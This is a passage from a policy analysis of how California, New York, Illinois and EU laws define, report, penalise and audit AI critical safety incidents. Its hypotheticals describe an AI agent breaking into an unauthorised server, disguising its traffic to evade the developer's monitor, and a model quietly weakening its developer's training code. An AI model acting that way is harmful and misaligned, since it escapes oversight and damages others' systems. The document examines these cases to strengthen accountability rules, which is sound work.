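In California, only the deception clause could make this reportable. The developer's staff would have to decide:

- whether the agent used "deceptive techniques" or simply found an unguarded way out;
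- whether it was subverting the developer's own controls or monitoring, and not just the other company's;
- whether this happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior";
- whether it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The staff could defend either answer to the question about the evaluation, because the developer designed the test to elicit hacking, but not of a stranger's server. A report is due only if they answer yes to all four questions. If they thought a yes was 70% likely on each question, and the questions were independent, the chance of four yeses would be 24%. The questions are probably related, which would raise that chance, but it can't exceed 70%.

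A developer could therefore sincerely conclude that it has nothing to report, and a developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment could give the same reasons for not reporting.

New York's definition would raise the same doubts, but its deadline works differently. Suppose that on day 3 an engineer reads a transcript in which the agent disguised its traffic to get past the developer's monitor, and on day 20 a committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident. New York requires a report within 72 hours of "a determination" that an incident has occurred or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If the transcript was enough for a reasonable belief, the report was due on day 6. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but doesn't define "discovering", so the report would be due on day 18 if the engineer discovered the incident and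 on day 35 if the committee did.

New York's wording should give a developer less reason to delay the committee meeting, though the developer might still argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later date. Illinois's wording avoids that argument because it mentions only the reasonable belief. Neither version helps if the engineer and the committee agree, rightly or wrongly, that the facts don't amount to an incident.

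The EU rules might cover this event more easily, but they also leave room for argument. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the files contained personal data, reading them might be such a breach. The code of practice also sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and mentions cyberattacks as an example. A developer that had signed the code would have to decide whether this breach was serious, and it could point out that the Act requires harm.

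### Observable events and matters of judgement

Federal rules require crash reports for self-driving cars mostly on the basis of things other people can see, such as a death or an inflated airbag. The state AI laws combine triggers that are usually observable, such as an injury, with terms that require judgement, such as "loss of control" and "causing". If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died that night, the developer would have to decide whether the shutdown caused the death.

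For the hypothetical case, an observable reporting trigger might be an agent logging in to a computer its operator had no permission to use. This trigger would also have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, without anyone having to assess how deceptive the agents were or the risk of catastrophe. But it would produce many trivial reports, for example when an agent opens a folder that a colleague forgot to lock. It would also miss a model that quietly weakened the code its developer was using to train the next model, because the model doing this would have had permission to use the developer's computers.

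Suppose 40 serious events happen in a year, 30 of familiar kinds and 10 of a kind that lawmakers didn't foresee. A rule with an observable trigger written for the familiar kinds might catch 95% of those and none of the others, which gives 28.5 reports on average. A judgement-based rule covers all 40, but it produces only 24 reports if developers decide not to report four in ten. It produces more reports than the observable trigger only if developers report more than about 71% of serious events.

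A law could combine the two by requiring developers to report every event on a list and anything else they consider serious. With the same numbers, this would produce 35.4 reports, made up of 28.5 from the list and six in ten of the 11.5 events that the list misses. The state laws also mix the two, but less effectively, because most of their observable conditions limit when the judgement-based ones apply. For example, a loss of control that injures nobody doesn't count as a loss of control for reporting purposes, however alarming it is.

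Lawmakers can also update a list as they learn about new kinds of harm. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois require yearly reports that can recommend changes to any part of their laws.

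### What a wrong label costs

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the state will discover an unreported incident and win in court, its expected penalty is at most $100,000. Many companies would pay more than that to avoid a week of bad publicity. New York caps penalties for later violations at $3 million, and so does Illinois, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. At the same odds, the expected penalty is at most $300,000. In the EU, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so its expected fine at those odds is at most €30 million.

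These calculations leave out lawsuits by injured people and the damage to a company's reputation if a cover-up emerges. But the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to report incidents, yet faces no penalty under those clauses if it doesn't.

All three state laws also forbid a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban doesn't apply if the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions have to hold, so an honest belief is not enough on its own.

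A developer that publicly denies having had any incidents, knowing that an event qualified as one, is not acting in good faith. One that misreads an ambiguous transcript after a careful review is probably safe. Biased judgement is harder to deal with because the staff believe what they wrote. The case then depends on whether their belief was reasonable, and a vague definition makes almost any reading easier to defend. The ban applies only to what a developer says. If a developer keeps quiet about an event, the state has to prove that the developer broke the duty to report.

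The laws rely on developers to write their own rules for risk thresholds. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and it can be penalised for not following that framework. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The laws therefore allow a developer to choose a lenient threshold but not to change one secretly.

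Developers don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. California instead requires a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of using them, normally every three months. The developer can set another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the state has to agree to it. These rules matter for thresholds like Anthropic's, where the evidence that research was speeding up came partly from unreleased models.

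### Employees who disagree with the label

Staff involved in changing a label may know the reason for the change, which outsiders usually can't tell from the records. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

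Vague definitions can help employees. A researcher who thinks the break-in was a reportable incident may have reasonable cause to say so even if the company reasonably disagreed. A researcher who sues over a dismissal, for example, has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway.

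SB 53's whistleblower protection has two important gaps. First, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many engineers who might see such an incident are not covered and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Second, SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among the people to whom a covered employee can safely disclose a concern. Two of the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were dismissed because of their contacts with evaluators. SB 53 would not clearly protect such contacts, even for a covered employee.

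Large developers in California must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee each month on what it has done about the report, and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. California's SB 53 already includes this process, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents a similar one in Illinois as an improvement on California's protections. Covered employees in both states can also use a state hotline, and the Illinois law forbids retaliation for good-faith reports of violations.

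The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general employment law. In the EU, the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act.

An internal reporting channel works best when a manager labels outcomes too leniently without the directors' knowledge. It is much less useful if the directors want the lenient labels. An employee may then do better to go to the Attorney General, who can check the complaint against the reports the state has received and see whether one is missing.

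### Rules for auditors

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with specialists in frontier model safety.

Illinois's AI safety bill requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which covers the safety framework, public reports and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in the next section, outside the audit's stated scope. LegiScan's history of the bill shows no amendment after the Senate passed that wording. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. Even under the bill's narrower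 wording, an auditor could examine the incident labels indirectly, because the developer must describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, and must follow that framework. But an auditor doing the minimum could check that a procedure exists without reviewing any event that staff had decided not to report.

The Act gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. Auditors could relabel a random sample of test runs under those conditions, although the Act doesn't specifically require them to. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

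Under the Act, neither the developer nor its auditor may have "a financial interest in the other party", and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. It could matter a great deal whether the term includes a joint business group like the one Anthropic and Accenture run.

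California's SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations as auditors, but does not require anyone to hire them. The governor approved the law on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's main author, calls the framework voluntary. The agency must set requirements for expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies the auditors assess. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes two kinds of audit, one checking compliance with state law and the other applying an advanced safety standard.

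A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. Auditors must register by 2029. These laws should make it easier to recognise a competent auditor, but a developer that prefers its own labels can choose not to hire one.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a voluntary pilot programme, passed by Connecticut in May 2026, in which up to five approved verification organisations will assess companies' AI systems against standards set by the state. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This benefit should attract more companies, but it also gives them more reason to prefer a lenient verifier, so the state will need to check the verifiers' work.

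### No official incident figures yet

None of the three states has yet had to publish a count of critical safety incidents. California's first yearly report is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. All three reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Individual incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so if OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to California, outsiders can't get that report by requesting it. Outsiders also won't be able to relabel a sample of incidents, or tell whether a low count means few incidents or few reports.

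Developers cannot be penalized under the New York and Illinois laws until those laws take effect. California's Attorney General can already seek penalties, but only through a civil action, so any case would normally leave a public record, unlike a developer's decision that it had nothing to report. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and the AI Act sets no date for publishing a count of the incidents they report.

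### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Two federal proposals would require more frequent outside checks than Illinois does, but neither had become law by October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a verification organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, also proposed audits twice a year. However, it would protect auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would reduce their legal risk if they carelessly approved a wrong label.

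The discussion draft would also override some state AI laws, and SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Even without pre-emption, the states can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state rule. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. A federal law could therefore strengthen the checks on developers' labels or replace the Illinois audits with something weaker.

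Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, would let the government act only if an evaluation found that "imminent catastrophic risk is posed". Evaluators would have to judge both how severe a danger was and how soon it might arrive. An evaluator who was sure of the danger but not of the timing might choose the label that would not let the government act.

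On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself illegal. But a signatory that falsely claimed to have the promised controls could still violate California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.
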